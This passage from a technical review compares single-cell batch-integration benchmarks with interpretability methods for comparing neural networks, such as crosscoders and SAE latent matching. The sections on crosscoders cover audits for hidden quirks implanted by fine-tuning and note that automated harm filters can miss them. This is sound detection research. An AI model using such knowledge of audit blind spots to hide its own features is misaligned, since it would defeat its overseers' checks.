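The benchmark shows how difficult it is to score predictions for new cell types. None of the available labels is correct for these cells, so an ideal method would spread its predictions over many labels, and the benchmark gave higher scores to methods that did. A classifier that guessed at random scored highest. Among the real methods, scGCN was one of the closest to random guessing, while scJoint tended to assign new cells to a similar known type with high confidence. Reducing the data to zeros and ones raised the novelty score of 13 methods, but 10 of those became less accurate on shared types, because they had lost information about every cell, including the new ones. A novelty score is therefore informative only alongside accuracy on cells that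 do have a counterpart.

For networks, the nearest equivalent of mapping to a reference is running one model's SAE on a modified copy of that model, as Borobia and colleagues did with a pruned copy. Adding trainable adaptors and a rule for rejecting latents would be a natural extension based on scArches, but only the analogy supports it. Interpretability researchers have mostly used crosscoders instead to look for features that have no counterpart.

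### Latents that only look exclusive

A crosscoder latent looks exclusive to one model if its direction in the other has zero length. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested this reading on Gemma 2 2B in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, comparing its base and chat versions. They found two ways that crosscoders with the older sparsity penalty can make shared latents look exclusive.

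They call one of these *complete shrinkage*. The penalty multiplies each latent's activation by the sum of its two direction lengths, so small contributions may not be worth their cost. Suppose a latent truly contributes an amount *s* to a model's activations. In a simplified case, the crosscoder chooses the contribution *c* that minimises

$$(s-c)^2+\lambda c$$

The solution is *c* = *s* − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a true contribution of 2 in the chat model becomes 1.5, and a true contribution of 0.4 in the base model becomes 0, so the latent looks exclusive to the chat model. The base model's share of the concept becomes part of the reconstruction error.

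The other is *latent decoupling*, in which the crosscoder represents one shared concept with separate latents for the two models. Suppose both models represent apologies with a strength of 1. A single shared latent has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Two latents, one for each model and each with a zero direction in the other, have a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 and reconstruct the activations equally well, so the penalty does not favour the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with a "chat-only" and a "base-only" latent pointing in exactly the same direction.

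*Latent scaling* tests whether an apparently exclusive latent is present in the other model after all. It takes the latent's direction in the chat model and finds the multiple of it that best explains the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_{\beta}\sum_t\big\|\mathbf{x}_t^{\text{base}}-\beta\,f_{jt}\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\big\|^2,\qquad \nu_j=\frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

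Here **x**ₜ is a model's activation vector at position *t* in the text, *f*ⱼₜ is the latent's activation there, and βᶜʰᵃᵗ comes from the same calculation on the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In the examples above, the ratio is 0.4/2 = 0.2 for the shrunken latent and 1 for the decoupled one. To tell the two problems apart, Minder and colleagues repeat the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model and on the reconstruction error. They accept a latent as chat-specific if the ratio is below 0.5 for the reconstruction and below 0.2 for the error.

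Most of the 3,176 latents that looked exclusive to the chat model in the older crosscoder failed this test. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of inputs. This removes the direct penalty on length and makes decoupling wasteful, because two latents take up two of the limited places. Most of the new crosscoder's exclusive latents passed. Some had clear meanings, such as one that responded to questions about the model's own experiences. Its activation was 57 when a user asked the model when it had been scared, and 16 when the user asked when people are scared.

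The team also tested whether the latents explain the chat model's behaviour. They added groups of latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and measured how close the output came to the chat model's own. At the start of each response, the half of the BatchTopK latents that looked most exclusive to the chat model closed 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the other half. In the older crosscoder, ranking by latent scaling picked out the useful latents, but ranking by direction length didn't.

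Even so, the dictionary missed a lot. Over full responses, replacing the reconstruction error had slightly more effect than replacing everything the crosscoder had learned, so some differences between the models probably have no latent. The method also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one with new triggers. Suppose the base model represents refusal only when the text describes someone refusing, and the chat model also represents it when a user makes a harmful request. A latent for harmful requests would look exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has the same direction. Biologists have a similar problem distinguishing a new cell type from a known type in a new state.

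### Reserving latents for each model

BatchTopK removes some features that falsely appear to have no counterpart, but crosscoders still learn shared concepts first. The *dedicated feature crosscoder* of Jiralerspong and Bricken sets aside part of the dictionary for each model. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, 6,554 latents could reconstruct only Llama's activations, another 6,554 only Qwen's, and the remaining 117,964 both. This leaves room for concepts that help reconstruct only one model's activations, because shared concepts cannot fill the whole dictionary.

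In the synthetic test, each simulated model had 51 of the 102 exclusive concepts. The second model's concepts went through a random linear map and a shift to imitate a different architecture. A latent counted as recovering a concept if their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8. The new design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, but it usually also produced more false positives. Some of these were latents in a reserved section that matched shared concepts, and others matched no concept.

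False positives are hard to avoid with this design because the researcher decides in advance how many latents are exclusive to each model. If someone compared a model with itself, the crosscoder would still reserve 6,554 latents for each copy, and any that became active would count as exclusive even though the copies are identical. A latent's being in a reserved section is therefore only a reason to test whether it is exclusive.

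With no known answers for real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken score exclusivity by trying to transfer a latent:

1. Fit a linear map, with a constant shift, between the two models' activation spaces, without using the crosscoder.
2. Use it to translate the latent's direction from its own model to the other.
3. Add the original direction to the first model's activations and the translated one to the second's, at several strengths, while both answer open questions such as "What's on your mind?"
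4. Have a language model rate the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 5 means the effect didn't transfer. Latents from the reserved sections scored 5 more often than the most exclusive-looking latents of a standard crosscoder, many of which scored 1.

But an effect can also fail to transfer because the map is poor. One latent with the top score made Llama talk about floating islands, while its translation made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Qwen probably has some representation of floating islands. Rare concepts contribute little to the average error that the map minimises, so the map may be inaccurate for them, and this could be another case where the analysis missed a counterpart. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that an exclusive latent has no direct linear counterpart in the other model's representations. The other model may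 still have learned the concept.

Their most convincing findings are latents that control behaviour. One Qwen latent controls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but strengthening the latent made it produce propaganda, and suppressing the latent made it answer more truthfully. Narrower latents covered topics such as the status of Taiwan and Hong Kong. A Llama latent made the model assert American superiority. All of these scored 5, and steering with the two main latents had almost no effect in the other model. In a comparison of two other models, the crosscoder found a latent the researchers had not been looking for, which controls GPT-OSS-20B's refusals on copyright grounds.

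Most of the latents in the reserved sections did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and the useful ones did not always recur. Across three training runs with different seeds, the Communist Party latent appeared in all three, but the American exceptionalism latent appeared in only two.

### Small changes after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow task may change a model's activations so little that a crosscoder ignores the difference. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term that rewards predicting the difference directly. If **a** and **b** are the activations of the original and fine-tuned models, the term is

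$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta=\big\|(\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{a})-(W_{\text{ft}}-W_{\text{base}})\,\mathbf{z}_\Delta\big\|^2$$

The matrices *W* contain the latents' directions in the two models. **z**_Δ contains only the activations of latents outside a designated shared group, so shared latents can't absorb the difference. To make the difference larger, the team also has each model answer general prompts, then runs both models on both sets of answers.

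Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten models that researchers had fine-tuned to have a known quirk, such as a false belief about baking or a word to keep secret. It found a latent that controlled or clearly reflected the quirk in all ten. An earlier design that reserves latents for shared features did so in six.

Kassem and colleagues report this as a false positive rate of 0%, compared with 40% for the earlier design. But they count a false positive whenever a method finds no working latent for a model, which is a miss. They tested the three top-ranked latents for each model, and in most cases only the highest-ranked one affected the behaviour, so many of the others were false positives in the usual sense.

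Their control experiment is more informative. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with an identical copy, and the relative lengths of the directions stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means both models use a direction equally. The method therefore found no difference where none existed. This is an easy control, though, because identical models have identical activations on the same text. A harder control would compare two copies fine-tuned on the same harmless data with different seeds. These copies would differ in ways that don't matter, so the comparison would show how often the method reports such differences as meaningful.

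The meaning of "exclusive" is also uncertain for these latents. Before fine-tuning, the model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. Adding one latent's direction to its activations made it agree. The original model's later layers could therefore already use this direction, even if the model rarely or never activated it. Fine-tuning may have changed when the direction is active without creating it.

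### How many flagged features are real

Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when real novelties are rare. Take the proportions of the synthetic test, with 102 exclusive concepts and 1,946 shared ones, and suppose that a detector finds 90% of the exclusive concepts and wrongly flags 5% of the shared ones:

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | 102 | 0.90 × 102 ≈ 92 |
| Shared | 1,946 | 0.05 × 1,946 ≈ 97 |

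Of the 189 flagged concepts, slightly under half are exclusive. In general, if a share π of all concepts is exclusive, the detector finds a share *r* of them and it wrongly flags a share *q* of the rest, then the share of flagged concepts that are real is

$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+q(1-\pi)}$$

If only 1% of concepts were exclusive, the share of flagged concepts that are truly exclusive would fall to about 15%. For that share to reach 90% at the original proportions, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.5% of the shared concepts.

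These rates are invented, and they aren't comparable with the "false positive rate" that Jiralerspong and Bricken report, which is the number of false alarms divided by the number of flagged latents. That calculation would give 51% here instead of 5%.

The same arithmetic applies to cells. The lung atlas rejected 22% of the cancer study's cells that had a counterpart. If 5% of the cells in another query were new, and the atlas rejected all of those and 22% of the rest, only about 19% of the rejected cells would be new.

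A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. Applying one with the same rates to the 189 flagged concepts would then leave about 83 exclusive concepts and 5 shared ones. But two crosscoders trained on the same text may make the same mistakes, so a different kind of test, such as steering, is a better second step.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

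Suppose that missing a real novelty costs *M* and checking a false one costs *F*. It is worth checking an item if the probability that it is new exceeds

$$\frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, an auditor should check any concept with more than a 1/21 chance (about 4.8%) of being exclusive. When 102 of 2,048 concepts are exclusive, the average chance is about 5.0%, so an auditor without a detector should check all of them.

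Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that safety audits are in this position, because overlooking a dangerous feature is worse than examining a harmless one. This is reasonable if the checks take little work, but their crosscoder reserves 13,108 latents for the two models together. Describing latents automatically took about 500,000 queries to a language model per experiment, and the researchers then examined those whose descriptions suggested possible harm. That filter can miss relevant latents. One of Kassem and colleagues' models had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, and one of the latents they found for it responded mainly to plain numbers, a description that would not alarm an auditor.

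In an atlas, calling a rejected cell "unknown" does little harm, because someone can label it later, whereas a wrong label may go unnoticed. Announcing a new cell type is more serious, since other laboratories may adopt the name and search for the type in their own data. In the *ACKR1* case, researchers could have ended up studying healthy veins as a feature of tumours. Atlas builders can therefore reject cells freely, provided they require much stronger evidence before naming a new type. A hospital looking for a few remaining cancer cells after treatment has more reason to follow up every suspicious cell.

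An audit that finds nothing may still have missed a feature. If a single crosscoder run misses a feature a third of the time, as the American exceptionalism results suggest, three independent runs would all miss it only about 4% of the time, but their combined list would contain the false alarms from all three.

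## How to check that an alignment is right

Nobody has a list of the features that truly match between two real networks. In biology, a partial substitute is to label the cells of each batch separately, integrate the batches and compare the result with the labels. Biologists can also run an integration method on data with no batch effect and see what it changes. Interpretability researchers rarely have reliable labels, but they can remove a feature from a network and measure the effect.

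### Mixing and conservation

Biologists score an integration on how well the batches mix and on how well the differences between cell types survive. A common score for both is the *silhouette*. For one cell, it is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where *a* is the cell's mean distance to the other cells in its own group and *b* is its mean distance to the cells of the nearest other group. The silhouette is close to 1 if the groups are well separated and close to 0 if they overlap.

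For conservation, the groups are cell types, and the score is the average of (*s* + 1)/2, where *s* is a cell's silhouette. This rescales the silhouette to run from 0 to 1. For mixing, the groups are the batches within one cell type. These should overlap, so the score is the average of 1 − |*s*|.

Suppose two batches each contain two T cells and two B cells. Before integration, cells of the same type are 1 apart within a batch and 3 apart across batches, and cells of different types are 6 apart. For mixing, every cell has *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, so *s* is 0.67 and the score is 0.33. For conservation, *a* is (1 + 3 + 3)/3 = 2.33 and *b* is 6, so *s* is 0.61 and the score is 0.81. A good integration would put all same-type cells 1 apart and keep different types 6 apart. A method that merges everything would put every pair of cells 1 apart.

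| Result | Mixing | Conservation | 40% mixing, 60% conservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No integration | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Good integration | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Everything merged | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Merging everything gets a perfect mixing score and a higher weighted total than leaving the data alone. The total is high partly because the silhouette still gives 0.5 for conservation when the cell types overlap completely. The adjusted Rand index would give about 0, lowering the total to 0.40. This is one reason to use several metrics.

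The 40/60 weighting comes from *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics* (Luecken, Büttner and colleagues, 2021), which tested 16 methods on 13 tasks with 14 metrics. Song and colleagues used it in their comparison of species, as did *A harmonized single-cell RNA-seq atlas of human localized and metastatic prostate cancers*. The prostate atlas also rescales every metric so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1, so each method's score depends on which others are in the comparison.

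On complex tasks, mixing the batches conflicted with conserving biological differences. The cells that line the lung's blood vessels do different work in the airways than in the tissue where gas exchange happens. Seurat and BBKNN merged these two groups, while Scanorama kept them apart. When Luecken and colleagues scaled the data before integration, mixing improved in 79% of comparisons and conservation got worse in 72%. The ranking of methods can therefore depend on how much weight each goal gets.

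Most conservation metrics can't detect the loss of a difference between cells that have the same label. For example, scGen takes the cell labels as input, and it removed the difference between the two groups of vessel cells because they had the same label. Luecken and colleagues therefore added metrics that need no cell-type labels, such as a measure of whether the data still show which cells are dividing.

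The Open Problems platform hosts a continuing version of this benchmark, which Mueller, Luecken and colleagues designed to keep methods, datasets and metrics consistent (*Batch Integration*). It lists 24 methods, 6 datasets and 17 metrics, but it has only 1,862 of the 3,162 expected results, and its automated checks report 57 serious errors. Some gaps are intentional, because one metric applies only to certain methods, but others make the rankings unreliable. For example, the original MNN method has the best adjusted Rand index of any real method, but it finished on only one of the six datasets.

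One of the benchmark's controls shuffles the cells' positions at random, which destroys all the biological structure. It ranks first on two of the mixing metrics and last on the conservation metrics that apply the same formulas to cell types instead of batches.

### The trouble with silhouettes

In *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025) found 66 papers in Nature Portfolio journals alone that used silhouette scores to measure mixing. They want researchers to stop using the unadjusted versions, mainly because these compare a cell's distance to its own group only with its distance to the nearest other group.

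Suppose two hospitals each supply two batches of T cells. Cells from the same hospital are all 1 apart, but cells from different hospitals are 10 apart. Every cell is then *a* = 1 from its own batch and *b* = 1 from the nearest other batch, so the mixing score is perfect despite the large batch effect between the hospitals. The same failure occurs in real data. On bone marrow data from two sites, the score was better for results with stronger batch effects, and on a breast cell atlas it ranked the worst integration first.

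Rautenstrauch and Ohler propose averaging over all the other batches. In the example, *b* becomes (1 + 10 + 10)/3 = 7 and the score drops to 0.14. Their version, BRAS, also replaces ordinary distance with cosine distance. The prostate atlas already uses BRAS.

Silhouettes are also a poor measure of conservation, because compact, round groups score higher and real cell types needn't have that shape. Rautenstrauch and Ohler got accurate rankings by combining the adjusted Rand index with CiLISI, which measures how many batches are represented around each cell within each cell type. *A Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Batch Integration Metrics and sBEE* (2026) argues more broadly that existing metrics capture only some aspects of integration quality.

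The same flaw could affect a comparison of many neural networks. If each company's models overlapped with each other but not with other companies' models, a score based on the nearest model would be high for every model.

### Correcting a batch effect that isn't there

A method can score well on both mixing and conservation and still distort data that needed no correction. Antonsson and Melsted tested for this by randomly splitting the cells of one dataset into two equal batches and running eight integration methods on them. They repeated the split 25 times and used datasets from human blood and intestine and from mouse brain and heart. The batch labels were meaningless, so a well-calibrated method should have changed almost nothing.

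All eight methods changed something, but by very different amounts:

| Method | Effect on data with no batch effect |
|---|---|
| Harmony | Smallest changes overall |
| Combat | Clusters nearly intact, but false gene differences in some tests |
| Seurat | Clusters mostly intact, many false gene differences |
| ComBat-seq, BBKNN | Extra clusters, some mostly from one false batch |
| MNN | Extra clusters, new neighbours for most cells, many false gene differences |
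| scVI, LIGER | Largest changes to clusters, new neighbours for most cells |

In the original blood data, between 154 and 179 of 2,000 genes differed significantly between B cells and one type of T cell, depending on the statistical model. After correction with MNN or Seurat, more than 800 differed. A biologist could have mistaken hundreds of these for real differences. Much of the error came from altering the expression counts, so Antonsson and Melsted suggest using the corrected data only to form clusters and running statistical tests on the original counts.

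For comparison, they also threw away half the sequencing reads from one batch. Only Combat and Harmony consistently changed the clusters less than this did. They recommended only Harmony. They think it did well partly because it corrects less where the batches are already mixed, and its results got worse when they tried to turn this off.

A calibration test has the opposite bias to a mixing score, because a method that did nothing would get a perfect score. Combat did well here but removes real batch effects less effectively than newer methods. The test may also be unfair to scVI. Antonsson and Melsted compared each cell's neighbours with those in a standard compressed version of the data, which is also the version that Harmony adjusts. scVI learns its own coordinates, so its neighbours would probably differ even without any batch labels. This may help explain why scVI did badly here but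 was among the better methods in Luecken and colleagues' benchmark. Running scVI with and without the false labels would isolate the effect of the correction.

### Removing a latent and its match

Two latents can look alike and still affect the network differently. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measured this in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors. The procedure, which Li calls the *output test*, works as follows:

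1. Train five SAEs with different seeds on one layer of the network.
2. Sample 128 latents from each SAE and find each one's partner in the other four SAEs, using the Hungarian algorithm on the decoder directions. This gives 2,560 pairs.
3. Remove one latent's contribution from the layer, run the later layers and record the change in the output, δ.
4. Do the same with its partner to get δ′.
5. Compare the two changes on 500 images that no SAE saw in training:

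$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\|\delta'-\delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2}$$

A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. This threshold is fairly strict. A partner with no effect would get ε = 1, and two changes of the same size must have a cosine of at least 0.875 to pass.

| Network and layer | Latents per SAE | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 20% | 12% |
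| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 52% | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 79% | 70% |

Two controls show that the passes aren't accidental. When Li matched latents to SAEs whose decoder directions had stayed random, none of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed. Li also shuffled the partners among trained latents, and none of those 4,608 pairs passed.

The two cosines in the table compare the latents' encoders and decoders, much as Paulo and Belrose did when they counted shared latents. Every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7, but at DINOv2's layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs with both cosines above 0.7 failed. A count based on cosines alone can therefore overstate how many latents do the same thing. Decoder direction alone is even less reliable. When Li made copies of the SAEs that kept every decoder direction but swapped the encoders around, each latent and its match had a decoder cosine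 of 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed.

Splitting explains few of the failures. Li replaced the single partner with a weighted combination of all the latents in the second SAE, fitted to reproduce the first latent's contribution. In the last setting, this only raised the number of passes from 1,790 to 1,852. The result doesn't rule out Gerasimov and colleagues' idea that different runs choose different axes for the same region, because fixed weights usually can't convert activations along one set of axes into activations along another.

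Running the later layers for every pair takes time, so Li tried to predict the outcome more cheaply. One rule uses only the two cosines, with thresholds of 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder. It was wrong for 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Another compares what the two latents add at the layer itself:

$$\epsilon_{\text{layer}}=1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

Here *c* is the decoder cosine, ρ is the co-activation and *r* is the ratio of the partner's activation strength to the first latent's. The rule predicts a pass if this error is at most 0.25. With *c* = 0.95, ρ = 0.9 and *r* = 1, the error is 0.29, so a pair can fail even when both similarities are high. The rule was wrong for only 23 to 34 pairs, while predicting that every pair fails would have been wrong for at least 304 in every setting. Li added the layer rule after seeing the first results, but it also beat the cosine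 rule on new images and on a second sample of latents.

One error persisted on three independent sets of images. The two latents had a layer error of 0.18 but an output error of 0.45, so the later layers responded to similar contributions quite differently. Li suggests using the layer rule to screen pairs and the full test where the final effect matters. At DINOv2's layer 6, the layer rule added 0.01 seconds per pair and the full test added about 1.1 seconds.

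The pass rates may not carry over to language models. Li trained the SAEs on 4,000 images, which for DINOv2 is about a million distinct tokens, each used about 80 times. Ghosh and colleagues found that latents recur more often with more data. The settings also differ in sparsity, with an average of 552 latents active per token in the first and 76 in the last, so depth alone may not explain the difference in pass rates.

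### When the similarity score itself misleads

Researchers often compare networks with one score for a whole layer, but superposition can make that score too low. Suppose one network has a separate neuron for each feature, and each neuron in another network mixes *n* features equally. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) shows that the best matches then have a correlation of only 1/√*n*. With three features per neuron, that is 0.58, even if both networks represent the same features.

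One team used soft matching to compare pairs of image classifiers that differed only in random seed. Replacing neurons with SAE latents raised the matching score in both layers they tested of a vision transformer and in a deep layer of ResNet50, but lowered it in a middle layer of ResNet50. Where features are already fairly separate, the SAEs' errors may outweigh their benefit. When the team used linear regression to predict one network's activations from the other's, latents were better inputs than neurons, but predicting latents from latents usually worked worse than predicting neurons from neurons.

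Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, extend the argument to *centered kernel alignment* (CKA) and *representational similarity analysis* (RSA). Both scores ask whether pairs of inputs that are similar in one network are also similar in the other. If two networks pack the same *n* features into *m* neurons in unrelated random ways, the expected score is roughly

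$$\frac{m}{m+n}$$

Two networks that each pack the same 1,000 features into 100 neurons would have a similarity score of about 0.09. Two networks that each have 500 neurons and 1,000 features, but share only half of those features, would score about 0.17. The second pair scores higher despite sharing fewer features because its features are less compressed. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations.

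Their evidence from real networks is weaker. They compared two image models, DINO and CLIP, and found that one model's SAE latents usually predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. But they trained the SAEs to make each model's latents reconstruct both models, and the latents had twice as many dimensions as the activations. Both choices would favour the latents even without superposition.

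Other effects make scores too high. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA gives even unrelated networks a positive score, which grows with the number of neurons relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which favors deeper models because they have more pairs of layers to compare.

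Their correction shuffles one network's inputs many times, so that its vector for a picture of a bridge might sit opposite the other network's vector for a cake recipe. The score that only 5% of shuffles exceed becomes the new zero point, τ:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

With τ = 0.50, a raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20. A researcher who reports the best pair of layers must also find the best pair separately for every shuffle. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same correction.

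Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. Earlier work had found that better language models are more similar to image models. After the correction, the correlation between similarity and language performance fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured with CKA, but stayed near 0.85 with a score based on shared nearest neighbours. As language performance improved, the models' nearest neighbours matched more closely, but the distances between inputs did not. This favours methods based on neighbours, such as MNN, over Gromov-Wasserstein matching, which relies on distances.

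The shuffling correction removes similarity that arises by chance. Superposition hides some of the similarity between networks, and the correction can't restore it, so a corrected score of zero is weak evidence that two networks have no features in common.

### A null test for networks

Gröger and colleagues test whether two networks are more similar than unrelated ones. The calibration test in genomics asks the reverse: how many differences does a method report when there are none? An equivalent for networks would have four steps:

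1. Train several copies of one model on the same data with different seeds.
2. Run the whole comparison on pairs of these copies, with new SAEs or crosscoders each time, and count the features it reports as exclusive.
3. Run the same comparison on the two models of interest.
4. Treat only the excess over the first count as evidence of a difference between the models.

Suppose a comparison of two models flags 900 features, while comparisons between seeds flag 640 to 760. The two models probably differ by more than retraining alone would explain, but the test doesn't show which of the 900 features are responsible. A method that never reported a difference would pass, so the test should also include models with known differences, such as the fine-tuned models with quirks that Kassem and colleagues used.

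This null is less exact than the one in genomics, because two training runs may really learn different features, whereas randomly dividing one set of cells creates no biological difference. To get an exact null, a researcher could train two SAEs with different seeds on random halves of one network's activations. Any feature that seemed exclusive to one half would be an error.

Researchers have already run parts of this test. Li kept the network fixed, so the share of failed pairs measures how often the SAEs alone create a difference. In the three settings, 88%, 59% and 30% of latents had a one-to-one match that failed to reproduce their effect. Paulo and Belrose's unmatched latents are the same kind of false difference, measured by cosine similarity. Nandan and colleagues compared separately trained copies of GPT-2 but matched neurons rather than latents. Longon and colleagues trained SAEs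 on separately trained networks but reported average similarity, not the number of exclusive features. Kassem and colleagues' control used two identical copies of a model rather than two models trained from different seeds.

None of these studies runs the full test, which is to train one model from two different seeds and compare the results using a method built to find features that only one network has. For small networks, much of what the test needs has already been trained. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) describes ReSi as covering 14 architectures with ten seeds each, which gives 45 pairs per architecture and dataset. Training a large language model even twice is expensive, so repeating only the fine-tuning would be more practical.

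### What intervention can settle

Interpretability researchers can test an alignment unusually directly by intervening on the network. They can remove each of two latents separately from the same network, on the same inputs, and compare the effects exactly, for thousands of pairs. If the effects agree, the latents do the same thing on those inputs, even if their directions or descriptions differ.

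The evidence is less direct across two networks. Their outputs have to be comparable, and moving a direction from one to the other requires a map that may be wrong, as with Jiralerspong and Bricken's exclusivity score.

Biologists can intervene as well, for example by turning down the same gene in two cell populations and comparing the responses. But they usually have to compare treated cells with different, untreated cells, and any batch effect between the treated and untreated groups can look like a response. The intervention also changes one gene rather than the whole cell type, and even identical responses wouldn't prove common descent.

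Two separately trained networks have no common descent to establish, so researchers can rely more on the networks' behaviour to judge whether an alignment is right. But they can only judge it for the inputs they try. If the test texts never mention tunnels, a latent for bridges and a latent for both bridges and tunnels could pass every test as a match.
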